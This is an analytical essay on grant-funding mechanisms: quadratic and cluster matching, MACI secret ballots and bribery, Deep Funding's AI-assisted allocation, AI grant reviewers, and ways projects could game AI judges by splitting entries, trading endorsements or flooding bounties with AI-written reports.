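Several project teams in round 20 were baffled by their results. WalletX had 689 donors, the most in its category, and raised the most money, but came second in matching. BerryLab ranked 20th in its category by both donors and donations, but 46th by matching, and received $147 less in matching than it had raised.

Another project, ICDevs, drew many of its supporters from outside Ethereum. Its founder calculated that its ratio of matching funds to donations ranked 271st out of 274. More than 80% of its donors had passed the wallet check, so Gitcoin suggested that the supporters' lack of variety might be the reason. The founder complained that a higher average donation seemed to help more than a larger number of donors, the opposite of what quadratic funding was supposed to do. The published formula does work this way whenever extra donors only repeat an existing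 pattern.

A version of this objection dates back to the pairwise formula. People who care about climate change may all support the same climate projects without speaking to each other, and the overlap reduces the match on their donations. One of the round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed said this had happened under cluster matching, when donors who had watched projects deliver over several rounds independently reached the same conclusion about them.

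Buterin accepted that his formula puts people with strong preferences at a disadvantage, but he thought this was often desirable. Close-knit communities can already fund what they need through social pressure or local taxes, so they need the subsidy less. A climate project could still do well by attracting people who otherwise agree on little.

That answer is reasonable for a town or a group of friends. It is much less convincing for users of an obscure programming tool, who may have the same needs but no way to tax or even find each other. The formula treats the two cases alike because its only input is where people donate.

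Gitcoin lets organisers choose between the two formulas or blend them, and advises against cluster matching for tight-knit communities. In the discussion of round 20, one of the designers said that they could easily strengthen the link between popularity and matching, but that this would somewhat weaken the protection against fake donors. The designer didn't think there was a right answer.

The formula may also reduce participation, because campaigning for new donors brings in less money. Half of the round managers interviewed worried about this. Others thought the formula encouraged donors to look at more projects.

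Neither formula helps if the colluders trick other people into donating. In the discussion of Buterin's proposal, one participant described two conspirators who run separate campaigns for fake projects and never donate to the same project. Most of the money comes from strangers who believe the campaigns. Buterin agreed that this was a risk and doubted that any funding mechanism could distinguish a real public good from a fake one that many people had been tricked into supporting.

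### How a secret ballot works

Buterin and colleagues expected donor cartels to break up because members would cheat, but on a public blockchain a cartel's leader can see who cheated. Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) is a voting system that hides this information from the leader. Buterin proposed it in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, and PSE, a team supported by the Ethereum Foundation, maintains it.

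Every voter registers a public key, and uses the matching private key to sign messages. A coordinator runs the vote:

1. Voters post messages on the blockchain, encrypted so that only the coordinator can read them. A message either casts a vote or replaces the voter's key with a new one.
2. After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages in order and ignores any signed with a key that the voter has already replaced.
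3. The coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the count is correct without seeing the votes.

Suppose someone pays Alice to vote for project X. She secretly replaces her key, votes for X with the old key and shows the briber that vote. The vote is on the blockchain, and Alice can prove what it contains, but it doesn't count because the old key is no longer valid. She can vote for a different project with the new key. The briber can't tell whether she replaced her key, so voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to. This property is called receipt-freeness.

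Secrecy makes it safe again for members of a cartel to break their promises. If 100 members promise equal donations and one gives nothing, the leader can see that the project received about 2% less than expected, but not who cheated. Secrecy may not protect a cheater in a pact between two founders, because if few other people donate, there is only one possible culprit.

Alice could also sell her private key, but the buyer would have to replace it before she did, and Buterin puts the chance of that at 50%. In his design, voters also leave a deposit that anyone with their key can take, so selling the key is risky.

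Readers found a gap in the proposal. The first person to vote can prove that they had not already changed their key, then make the key unusable so that no later vote can replace their first. Buterin replied that voting software could change everyone's key as soon as voting opens, making it hard for any particular voter to be first.

### What voters must trust, and what still works for a briber

According to PSE's *Welcome to MACI*, a dishonest coordinator can't block votes or falsify the count, but can break the protection against collusion. The coordinator sees how everyone voted and could tell a briber. PSE (2025) planned to start dividing this role among several parties that year. *Adding anonymization to MACI* suggests hiding voters' identities even from the coordinator, but bribery resistance would still depend on the coordinator's honesty.

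MACI also depends on each person having only one registered key. Someone with 100 keys can secretly cast 100 coordinated votes, so a secret ballot needs identity checks at least as much as a public one.

Bribery remains possible in other ways. A voter could keep their key in a tamper-proof device that prevents them from changing it secretly. Umarkhaneth and Joel describe a cruder method, in which a briber pays people to film themselves donating in the last half hour. The donors could still change their votes, but many wouldn't bother. Friends who trust each other can collude without proof of how each of them voted.

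A briber can also pay voters based on the result. *MACI and group bribe attacks* describes a contract that automatically pays every registered voter if the briber's side wins, and compares its cost with that of ordinary bribery in a vote between two options.

Suppose there are 1,000 voters, and each would lose $10 if the briber won. If votes are public and each vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, a voter expects to lose only one cent by voting for the briber, so bribing everyone costs about $10. If votes are secret, the briber must offer each voter more than $10, or over $10,000 in total. Secrecy multiplies the cost by the number of voters in this example, but the exact factor depends on how close the vote is. A briber who stands to gain more than $10,000 may still pay.

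The post suggests adding fake voters to the register, so the briber has to pay for them too. This works only if the briber can't find out which voters are real.

### Secret ballots in practice

Umarkhaneth and Joel tested whether MACI had reduced kickbacks by comparing Zuzalu's first set of rounds, which were public, with its second, which used MACI. They expected donations to vary more and donors to resemble each other less when donations were secret.

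The results were mixed. In the technology round, a measure of the variety of donation amounts on an average day rose from 1.25 to 1.73, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same measure fell from 1.87 to 1.48 in one events round and to 1.79 in another. Donors in the technology round were about as similar to each other as before, and one of the events rounds had significantly more pairs of very similar donors. Kickback accusations became far less common, but the community had also agreed on clearer rules.

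None of this shows that MACI failed. The second set of rounds funded different events, and people may have supported the ones near their homes. Bribery is also hard to detect from donation patterns, whether or not the ballot is secret.

Gitcoin used MACI again for a privacy round in autumn 2025. *GG24 Privacy Round Retrospective* (Guilding, 2025) reports 7,427 votes and 35.41 WETH, a token worth the same as ether, for 93 projects. The number of voters may have been much lower, since one person could support several projects. The organisers checked identities with Human Passport. They wanted secrecy mainly to stop people from following the crowd and were not worried about coercion. They didn't know whether large, organised communities had swung the result. The round shows that a secret ballot can handle thousands of votes, but not that it prevents bribery.

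It also had practical problems. The organisers had to replace the voting contracts at the last minute, and five projects had to apply again. One voter tried several times and still wasn't sure their votes had gone through. dwddao and colleagues say that such difficulties have limited MACI to medium-sized votes.

In principle, organisers could use both MACI to deter bribery and cluster matching to reduce the effect of friends who vote together. Umarkhaneth and Joel knew of no round that had done this and expected it to be technically difficult. Combining them would also make the results harder to question. After round 20, Gitcoin published its code and donation data, so ICDevs could look into why its match was low. With a secret ballot, a project would have to accept that its donors were too similar without seeing who they were.

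## Where do AI systems already score or allocate grants?

Cluster matching and secret ballots are meant to repair a system in which projects earn more by attracting more supporters. Deep Funding instead pays projects according to predictions of what expert jurors would say, and nobody donates to the projects or votes for them.

### From a few comparisons to thousands of payments

*Deep Funding* describes a three-layer graph with Ethereum at the top, the projects that matter to it directly (called seed nodes) in the middle, and the other software that each of those projects uses at the bottom. Money flows down the links according to their weights. Each seed node also needs an originality score, the share of its credit that belongs to its own work. The browser Brave might score 20%, because its developers started from Google's Chromium code. Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, might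 score 80%, because it uses little outside code.

Jurors compare two projects at a time and say which is more valuable to Ethereum, and by what factor. Suppose they answer that A is worth four times as much as B, B twice as much as C, and A four times as much as C. These answers conflict, because the first two imply a factor of eight between A and C. The organisers choose the weights whose ratios come closest to all the answers, measured in logarithms. The best fit here makes A worth 3.2 times as much as B and 5 times as much as C, so A gets 66% of the money, B 21% and C 13%. A method called Huber loss limits how much one extreme answer can affect the result.

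The organisers have since added a prediction market to the original contest between models. For each project, traders can buy a token that pays one cent for every percentage point the jury gives the project. Someone who buys a token at 3 cents gains a cent if the jury gives the project 4%. Prices should therefore settle near the share that informed traders expect the jury to give, and these prices determine how the funding is divided.

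Traders can limit their bets to the projects they know, while contestants had to submit a weight for everything. The market also lets a small jury influence prices it doesn't check. Traders don't know which originality scores or dependencies the jury will check, so they have a reason to price all of them carefully. The jury can also examine a project whose price swings or looks manipulated, and then replace the price with its own judgment.

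Both the contest and the market pay people for predicting the jurors' judgments, even when the jurors are wrong. *Deep Funding* argues that prices could be more accurate than the jury, because traders who don't know the jurors' biases will fall back on their best estimate of a project's true value. This is plausible if the jurors' errors are random. But if experts in general overrate famous projects, traders can predict that mistake without knowing who the jurors are, and profit by copying it.

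### The trial run

The trial covered 45 code repositories from three groups of Ethereum developers. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* offered $30,000 in prizes for models and another $20,000 to people who improved the contest. According to the organisers' status update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, jurors made 700 comparisons, of which 628 are public, and developers submitted 30 entries. The organisers used the winning model's weights to divide money among the repositories, but the update doesn't give the amount. The payment service Drips was still waiting for the payout when it reported on the third quarter of 2025.

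Traders also put more than $10,000 into a market on the same 45 repositories. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with, and five made a profit while three made a small loss. The organisers saw this as good news for a system that rewards people for accurate judgments. But they had supplied about $44,000 for traders to trade against, and they got back about $38,000. Since one trader's gain is another's loss, the traders' combined profit must have come from the roughly $6,000 the organisers lost. The organisers regard this loss as the price of information. It would be a fair price if trading brought the weights closer to the jurors' answers, but the organisers assume this in their update without reporting a test.

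### The $350,000 round

The Ethereum Foundation and Gitcoin provided $350,000 for the next Deep Funding round, which was part of Gitcoin's round 24 in October 2025. The winning model from the trial selected 80 of the 201 repositories that had applied or that experts had suggested. The organisers then removed 27 that had no recent code changes or whose maintainers described them as apps. They carried over 44 from the trial without any checks and added Deep Funding's own repository, which brought the total in the round to 98.

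The update calls this process "primarily algorithmic". The model made the biggest cut, rejecting 121 repositories, but 45 of the 98 admitted did not have to pass its screening. The organisers also made their own project eligible for funding, which they describe as an effort to make the mechanism pay for itself.

One market then sets the weights of the 98 repositories, a second sets their originality scores, and a third sets their dependencies' shares. In the organisers' example, go-ethereum, a program that runs the Ethereum network, has a weight of 10% and so receives $35,000. Its originality score is 80%, so it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. A dependency with a 20% share would get $1,400 of that.

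The real payments would probably be smaller. When the organisers wrote the update, the leading repository had a weight of 3.3%, and go-ethereum had 3.1%, or $10,850 before part of it went to its dependencies. The organisers expect payments to follow Zipf's law, under which second place gets half as much as first, third gets a third as much, and so on. With 98 projects, the leader would then get 19%, so the market's weights were much more equal than the organisers expected.

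Dependencies would get very little on average. The contest lists 3,677 links between projects and their dependencies. If every project kept 80% of its money, these links would share $70,000, or about $19 per link. The organisers want to track how many recipients claim their money.

### How much did people decide?

At the time of the update, the organisers had about 500 judgments from 50 evaluators. Only about 200 of these compared the 98 main repositories, which form 4,753 possible pairs. Trades totalled just $1,500. According to the update, prices hardly move if the organisers supply too much money for others to trade against. With so little trading, many prices probably stayed near their starting values, which came from the trial's winning model and, for dependencies, from another AI system.

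Allan Niemerg, one of the organisers, built the app that jurors use and describes the results in *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026). After about three months, the app had about 50 logins, and roughly 20 jurors had completed every step. Buterin had shared the launch announcement, but most of the data came from people the organisers contacted personally. A committee of three, including another organiser, decides which judgments are good enough to count.

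AI also advises the jurors. The app shows them a summary of each repository and suggests which of the two is more valuable and by how much. Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature. For the suggestions, Niemerg first had a model imitate individual jurors, but it tended to choose option A and to answer "5x". Niemerg then based the suggestions on weights by David Gasquez, a data scientist, and told the model to disagree with those weights less than 10% of the time.

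Gasquez has also entered the contest that the jurors' answers will decide. If jurors follow the advice, their answers will move closer to one competitor's earlier work. Nothing suggests that Gasquez sought an advantage, and Niemerg also invited other model builders to contribute suggestions.

AI did most of the work on dependencies. Niemerg started with 13,099 links and had an AI agent search each project's code for dependencies that the project didn't use directly. The search cost $10–15. Niemerg reports that the agent ruled out roughly 79% of the links, but the 5,314 that remained are 41% of 13,099, so one of these figures must be wrong. A language model then compared pairs of dependencies. Before choosing, it had to argue for each one and consider questions such as what would break without it and how hard it would be to replace.

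The resulting weights became the market's starting prices. Niemerg also gave the projects' maintainers a form pre-filled with these weights, and they typically needed to correct only four to seven entries. Several maintainers said the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. One maintainer gave a dependency much more weight because of upcoming work that the AI had no information about.

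### What the models learned

The contest doesn't require much AI. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a forum thread where contestants explain their methods, one entrant describes scoring all 98 repositories by hand and then adjusting how unequal the shares were. Others trained statistical models on GitHub data or used language models as jurors.

For dependencies, two entries largely predicted how people would edit weights that an AI had already filled in on the maintainers' form. Anas used those weights as the main guide to the jury's answers, because most people probably change only a few of them. Another entrant trained a model on 45 measures and found that a dependency's rank in the AI-generated weights accounted for 60% of the model's predictive gain.

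Anas also tested PageRank, the method behind tea's scores, on the main repositories, and reports in the same thread that its correlation with the jury's weights was −0.13. With so few repositories, that is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. Jurors gave the highest weights to technical specifications and the programs that run the network, but other packages rarely depend on these. Tea and Deep Funding both set out to reward important open-source software, but they would have paid very different projects.

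### An unfinished round

The organisers planned to settle the market and pay the projects after Gitcoin's round 25 ended. In June 2026 they released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories, and one contestant reached first place on the public leaderboard by copying them. The final ranking also depends on judgments the organisers have held back. Gitcoin's forum listing of 30 November 2026 shows activity in the contestants' thread on 26 November, but the listing includes no post about final results or payments. More than a year after the round began, it is still unclear whether any of the $350,000 has reached the projects.

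### Predicting a round before it happens

In 2025, Gitcoin tested a more cautious use of AI. Before donations opened in round 23, it asked developers to predict how the round would divide $1.5 million. They had 36 hours after applications closed and submitted 11 models. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports an error of 0.016 for the winner, Gasquez, and 0.034 for the worst entry, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. These errors are the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual amounts. If they are shares of the total, as their size suggests, the winning model was typically off by 1.6 percentage points, or $24,000.

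Random guessing is an easy benchmark to beat. The retrospective doesn't compare the models with a simple forecast that each project repeats its previous result. That would be a fairer test, because the useful predictors included how much each contributor had given in past rounds.

The predictions didn't affect any payments. The retrospective suggests that organisers could use them in place of a round's results if attackers distort it, or investigate projects that do much better than predicted. Such a project might have fake donors, but it might also be a good new project with no history. If predictions replace the results, they will favour whatever past rounds rewarded, including any collusion that nobody caught, because the model was trained on those rounds.

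### Letting AI choose the recipients

Tenfold, which operates Polybrain, describes it as the first AI grant allocator programme. Polybrain selected ten teams on Polygon, a blockchain network, and offered each 40,000 POL, the network's token, in instalments as they completed their work. According to *Tenfold Polybrain S2 Grant Program Thread*, five teams dropped out. The reasons included fraud, a legal structure too complicated for the identity check, changes of direction, and moves to another blockchain.

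Tenfold says the AI was good at identifying fraudulent applications and finding promising ones that people had overlooked, but gives no numbers for either. At least one fraudulent team got through the selection. Identity checks and payment by instalments probably limited the damage, as they do at the Sovereign Tech Fund. We can't tell whether the AI chose worse than people would have, because there was no comparison group and some teams left for reasons no reviewer could have foreseen. One of the remaining teams had received half its grant when a fall in the price of POL prevented it from finishing.

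### A test against human reviewers

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social science research, compared AI with people. Each year it receives more than 70 proposals, and non-specialist reviewers shortlist about 15. Its AI system prepares a literature review and several analyses of each proposal. An AI agent then compares pairs of proposals more than 1,000 times, and a rating method from chess turns the results into a ranking. This took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

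Stanford Impact Labs tested the system on more than 200 applications from four years of past funding. The AI was as good as the human reviewers at identifying the proposals that eventually won grants. This benchmark probably favours the humans, because a proposal they had kept off the shortlist had little chance of winning. But the AI agents might have had an unfair advantage too, if they found announcements of the grants while researching the proposals. Stanford Impact Labs doesn't say how it prevented this.

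In the 2025–26 funding cycle, it showed the AI's reports to decision makers before they had finished the shortlist. The reports influenced some close decisions and raised points that reviewers had missed. People still review every proposal and make the decisions.

The test had no adversary, because the past applicants had written for human readers and had no reason to work out what an AI would reward. Stanford Impact Labs told current applicants about the AI and let them opt out, but it didn't test whether someone could improve their ranking by writing for the AI. Its results are good evidence that AI can match generalist reviewers on honest applications, but little evidence of how it would handle dishonest ones.

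### From advice to control

Other programmes use AI in less documented ways. A programme in Gitcoin's round 24 awarded up to $155,000 to 19 projects. *GG24 Solutions Development Grants Retrospective* (LuukDAO, 2025) describes its method as human evaluation with AI-assisted analysis. AI has a much larger role in Giveth's "Causes", which are collections of 5 to 50 projects that anyone can put together (Giveth, 2025, *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap-up*). Donors give to the whole collection, and an AI agent periodically distributes the money to the projects it finds most active and impactful.

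The table runs from the least AI control over payments to the most.

| Programme | What the AI does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin's 2025 prediction challenge | Predicts the results | All payments |
| Solutions Development Grants | Helps analyse applications | Who gets a grant |
| Stanford Impact Labs | Ranks proposals and explains the ranking | The shortlist and the grants |
| Polybrain | Evaluates applications to select teams | Identity checks and whether teams have earned each instalment |
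| Deep Funding, $350,000 round | Screens new repositories and sets starting prices | Other entry rules, trades and jury judgments |
| Deep Funding, trial run | Sets every repository's share | The comparisons that pick the winning model |
| Giveth Causes | Divides the donations | Which projects belong to a Cause |

Only the last three are clearly AI allocators. Polybrain may be one too, but Tenfold's thread doesn't say whether people could overrule the AI's choices.

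### Can anyone automate the choice of what to fund?

The main argument for AI allocation is scale. A model can extend a few careful judgments to thousands of links at little extra cost, while Optimism's badgeholders struggled with a few hundred applications.

Asking jurors for comparisons may also produce larger differences in payments. *Deep Funding* complains that Octant, another funding programme, once gave Grow the Pie, an analytics dashboard, as much as it gave Protocol Guild, which collects money for the developers of Ethereum's core software. Jurors who have to say how many times more valuable one project is than another can't avoid the question by giving every project a similar amount.

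AI allocation should also reduce campaigning. Projects no longer benefit from recruiting more donors, so a useful library with few fans has a better chance. Lobbying could still work, because the organisers had 50 evaluators and a committee of three, far fewer people to persuade than the donors in a quadratic funding round.

*The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by a participant in Deep Funding, objects that choosing what to fund is a political question. It calls this a "wicked problem", a term design theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973. Such problems have no agreed definition and no point at which anyone can declare them solved, and their solutions are better or worse instead of true or false. No calculation can prove that maintaining an old library matters more than attracting new users. Anyone who chooses a formula that pays projects according to transaction fees has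 already taken a position on this. The essay argues that a complex model makes the position harder to see, because the people running a project can't trace why it received a particular amount or find anyone to hold responsible.

Deep Funding's originality score measures how much credit belongs to a project instead of its dependencies, so an old, well-maintained program can score highly. The essay wrongly cites the score as an example of valuing novelty over maintenance. Still, somebody had to decide that dependencies deserve a share, which was a choice about values.

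Deep Funding's supporters reply with Buterin's image of AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. On this view, the jurors decide what matters, and the models apply the jurors' values to cases the jurors have no time to judge. A jury with different values would pick a different model. The essay praises this idea but criticises how Deep Funding carried it out, including how it chose its jurors.

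The reply is convincing only if the jurors have real control. They have to judge what is "valuable to Ethereum", which could mean what people use today or what the network will need in ten years. Jurors who interpret the phrase differently answer different questions, but the fitted weights still combine their answers. In the $350,000 round, the jurors also saw AI suggestions first, and few jurors finished.

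The essay proposes an assembly of 30 to 50 randomly selected people to agree on principles. Each participant in a funding round would then have a personal AI agent that reads the applications and makes recommendations for the participant to approve or reject. For thousands of tiny payments, the agents would act alone within set limits, and people would check samples. The essay accepts a good deal of automation and disagrees with Deep Funding mainly over who sets the aims and whether people can overrule the results. The proposal is untested, and the essay admits that language models invent facts and tend to agree with their users.

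In the discussion under the prediction challenge's retrospective, its author suggested a simpler arrangement in which models produce several lists and funders choose one. Everyone would then at least know who made the decision. But the retrospective also warns that organisers might pick the list that most favoured their associates.

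## What becomes of fake identities and collusion when an AI scores the work?

Under quadratic funding, 100 fake accounts that give $1 each can claim $9,900 from the matching pool. If an AI judge reads the project's code and never sees a list of donors, those accounts have no effect on the project's score.

That protection disappears if anything the judge reads depends on a number of people, such as a project's stars, users or contributors, because fake accounts can inflate these counts. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, one contestant warns that projects could game the scores with artificial code changes or inflated usage. Attackers who can't use fake identities have to change the entries themselves or the evidence about them.

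| Attack on donations | Likely replacement | Evidence for the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fake donors | One project entered several times, in pieces or as copies | Deep Funding's organisers tried to prevent it, but nobody has documented an attack on an AI allocator |
| Founders who back each other | Projects that cite, star or depend on each other | Documented at tea, which used a formula, and inferred for AI judges |
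| Donors who expect a favour in return | Bought stars and testimonials | Sellers offer stars openly, but their effect on AI judges is an inference |
| Airdrop farming with scripts | AI-written contributions in bulk | Documented in programmes that pay for bug reports |

### Why splitting a project can pay

Many funds divide their money in proportion to scores. In such a fund, an owner who splits a project into pieces gains if the pieces' scores add up to more than the original score and loses if they add up to less.

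Suppose ten projects each score 8, so each gets 10% of the pool. One owner then splits their project into four entries, and the judge gives each a 5. These entries have 20 of the new total of 92 points, so the owner's share rises to 21.7%, while the other nine projects fall to 8.7% each. If the pool is $100,000, the owner receives an extra $11,739 for the same work. To keep the shares unchanged, the judge would have had to give each entry a 2.

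A judge that scores quality probably won't do that, because a quarter of a well-written program is still well written. If each piece scored 8, as the original did, the owner would get 30.8%. Copying takes even less effort than splitting, and some of tea's fake packages were copies of others.

The other owners can split their projects too. If all ten do so, each gets 10% again and the judge has 40 entries to read. But if nine split and one doesn't, the honest owner's share falls to 4.3%.

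Deep Funding makes it less profitable to split a project into several repositories by asking jurors how many times more valuable one project is than another. A juror who thinks a piece is worth a quarter of the whole can say so. Some people wanted to drop the multiplier and ask only which project is more valuable. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers kept it partly to avoid spreading the money evenly, which would favour people who split their projects. They don't describe anyone who did this for the money.

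The multiplier helps only if the answers are proportional to real differences in value. If a judge's scores grow with the square root of value, splitting a project into four equal pieces doubles its total score, because each piece gets half the score of the whole. For the same reason, square-root voting rewards people for dividing their tokens among several wallets.

An AI judge could compress differences even more, like the early adviser in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that tended to answer "5x". Suppose a project is worth 20 times as much as a small rival. This adviser would have valued it at only five times the rival. If the owner had split it into ten pieces, each worth twice as much as the rival, the adviser would probably have valued each piece at five times the rival, or 50 times in total. Niemerg replaced this version, so the example is hypothetical.

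### When a threshold punishes honest projects

A minimum score can instead penalize a team for dividing its work among repositories. Suppose again that nine projects score 8, and a tenth team has always kept its work in three repositories that score 5 each. Without a minimum, the team gets 15 of the 87 points, or 17.2%. With a minimum of 6, it gets nothing, although it might have scored 8 if it had kept everything in one repository.

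Something similar happened to Grow the Pie, the analytics dashboard. It keeps its code in three repositories, and none was good enough to qualify for the $350,000 round. The organisers had told jurors to judge the code in a repository, not the organisation behind it. The organisers now suggest grouping related repositories.

Grouping would also stop an owner from openly splitting a project. But it works only if the organisers know which repositories belong together, and a dishonest owner could submit each piece under a different name. The organisers would then have to check applicants' identities instead of donors'.

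The organisers have also proposed limiting future rounds to 128 projects. They expect payments to follow Zipf's law, which would give the project in 20th place a twentieth of the leader's payment. If that project split into four equal entries, each would earn an eightieth of the leader's payment, enough to stay in the round. If the project in 50th place did the same, each entry would earn only a two-hundredth and could miss the cut. The limit therefore deters small projects from splitting more than it deters large ones.

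*Deep Funding* adds a deposit for anyone who proposes a new entry, and they lose the deposit if the entry doesn't reach the top 128. This would deter people from submitting worthless entries, but an owner who splits an entry into pieces would lose nothing if all the pieces made the list.

### What the theory of false names settles

Economists call a rule false-name-proof, or sybil-proof, if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) gives an exact condition for this in a system where people pass a question from friend to friend until someone answers it. Everyone on the successful chain gets a reward, so a participant can cheat by adding a second account of their own. The rule prevents this only if one account's reward is at least as large as the combined reward for the two accounts that replace it. The same test applies to a project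 that is split into parts.

Participants can also pose as fewer people than they are. If a combined entry scores more than its parts do separately, unrelated teams can gain by entering together. Tang and Zhang (2023) use "collusion" in this narrower sense in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*. They prove that no rule for these chains can prevent both fake identities and this kind of collusion and still pay everyone.

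To prove this, let a, b and c be the rewards for three neighbours in a chain, and suppose one person could take all three places or act under a single name. That person could split into two accounts, and either account could split again. To make both steps unprofitable, the reward for the single name must be at least (a + b) + (b + c), or a + 2b + c. To make merging unprofitable, that reward must be at most a + b + c. Both conditions can hold only if b is zero or negative, so the person in the middle doesn't get paid.

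This theorem doesn't apply to ordinary grants, where payments don't depend on a place in a chain. A fund that pays in proportion to scores can prevent both tricks, but only if the score of every whole equals the sum of the scores of its parts. The score must therefore be proportional to a quantity that sums in the same way. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) examines rules that share rewards in proportion to each player's capital. These rules are sybil-proof but favour the players with the most capital.

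A software fund would need a different quantity, and the obvious ones are easy to fake. Splitting a project into pieces doesn't change its total lines of code or transaction fees, but an AI can write as many lines as anyone wants, and a project's owner can pay the fees to themselves. Splitting does increase total downloads, because someone who needs four pieces of a program has to download all four.

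Value is the hardest thing to divide. If a program needs both halves of an encryption library, it fails when either half is missing. When an AI compared dependencies for Deep Funding, it considered what would break without each one. By that test, each half looks as important as the whole library, so splitting the library could double its total score. To prevent this, a judge would have to recognise that the two halves share the same credit, which it can't do if it reads each entry separately.

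### Projects that vouch for each other

An AI judge, like quadratic funding, can count coordinated support as independent. If ten projects recommend a library but the same group of friends runs all ten, their recommendations are closer to one opinion than to ten.

Suppose a judge starts with a 10% chance that a project is useful and doubles the odds for every endorsement. Ten independent endorsements raise the chance to 99%. If nine of the ten merely repeat the first, the chance should be only 18%. Language models don't calculate the odds this way, but any judge that treats linked endorsements as independent will be too confident.

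Endorsements are also cheaper than donations. In Pasquini's ring of 25 founders, each founder had to risk $100. If 25 projects all endorse each other, each gets 24 endorsements for free. Members can check whether the others kept their promises to endorse them, because stars, dependencies and published testimonials are public. A secret ballot can hide who voted for a project, but an endorsement has to be visible to serve as evidence.

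*Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, uses "wash" for fake value created by real people who build on each other's worthless work. If project A depends on B, B on C and C on A, software can detect the circle. But the group could instead arrange its projects in layers, like ordinary software, and the post argues that nothing in the dependency graph can then distinguish them from honest ones.

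This is correct if the two graphs have exactly the same shape, because a rule that uses only the shape must treat them alike. The post's measurements are less relevant because they test whether the graph can predict jurors' choices, not whether it can expose a fake project. A model trained on the graph predicted the choices of Deep Funding's jurors with about 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, which shows that the graph contains little information about what jurors value. Adding data on popularity and funding raised the accuracy to about 60%.

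The graph can still help if the organisers already trust part of it. The fake packages on npm had many dependents, but almost no real software seemed to rely on them. The post accepts this kind of outside evidence and proposes paying a project only after independent people use it, with a refundable deposit in the meantime. But the organisers would still have to check identities to establish that these users are real and independent.

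Stars may be less useful to attackers than their low price suggests. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found that adding data on stars and forks made their predictions of the jury's weights worse. The most useful addition was data on whether the same developers had contributed to both a project and its dependency. This and other changes cut the model's error by 12.2%. Two colluding developers could create such a link by making small changes to each other's code. That would take more effort than buying stars, but it wouldn't require fake accounts. The contestant didn't test this attack, so it is an inference.

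Dependencies also determine where some of the money goes. One design goal listed on Gasquez's page on *Deep Funding* is for markets to reveal dependencies instead of projects declaring them. If projects declared their own, an owner could add a friend's package, or move code into a new package and collect money for both. The amounts are small for now, since the average link would bring in only about $19.

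### When contributions cost almost nothing

An attacker who can use AI to produce new work with little effort doesn't have to split old work. The best-documented case involves curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its bug bounty programme, which rewarded people for reporting security flaws, ran from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

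At that price, a report with a 1% chance of success is worth about $11.50, probably much more than it costs to generate with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop, his term for worthless AI-written reports. Only about 5% described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

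Each report took three or four members of the security team 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. When 5% of reports were genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours on reports per genuine vulnerability. At 15%, it would have spent 10 to 80 hours.

Stenberg tried several defences before he ended the bounty. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he first required people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, so fake identities were useful again, this time for submitting work. Stenberg rejected an entry fee, partly because it would also keep out some people with real findings.

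Stenberg's 2026 posts, including *The pressure*, describe what happened next. The number of reports fell at first. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. For several days in October, curl received about ten reports a day (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). The hundreds of reports from recent months all involved AI, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, considers them typically accurate.

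Removing the reward may have driven away the people who sent junk, but AI tools also improved at around the same time. Google still offered money in autumn 2026, and Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the company stopped accepting one class of reports because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Better models had not eliminated junk where money was available. But Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties in 2025 and saw no surge in junk, so money alone can't explain it.

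Accurate reports created a different problem. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg writes that they take longer to check, at hours to days per issue. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he describes key maintainers as overloaded and announces that curl will handle less serious reports in public so that more people can help.

Many of these reports are correct but unimportant. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last was completely wrong, because its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described. Stenberg adds that AI tends to find bugs that no user has encountered.

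The scanner's operators weren't trying to earn a reward, and curl had asked to take part. But someone could use the same kind of tool to farm a fund that pays for contributions. If an AI judge gave each of 36 minor bug fixes a score of 2, they would total 72 points, as much as the nine honest projects in the earlier example. Each fix would be real, so a fraud check wouldn't catch them. The judge would have to recognise how little the fixes matter, but the scanner's reports suggest that AI finds problems more reliably than it judges their importance.

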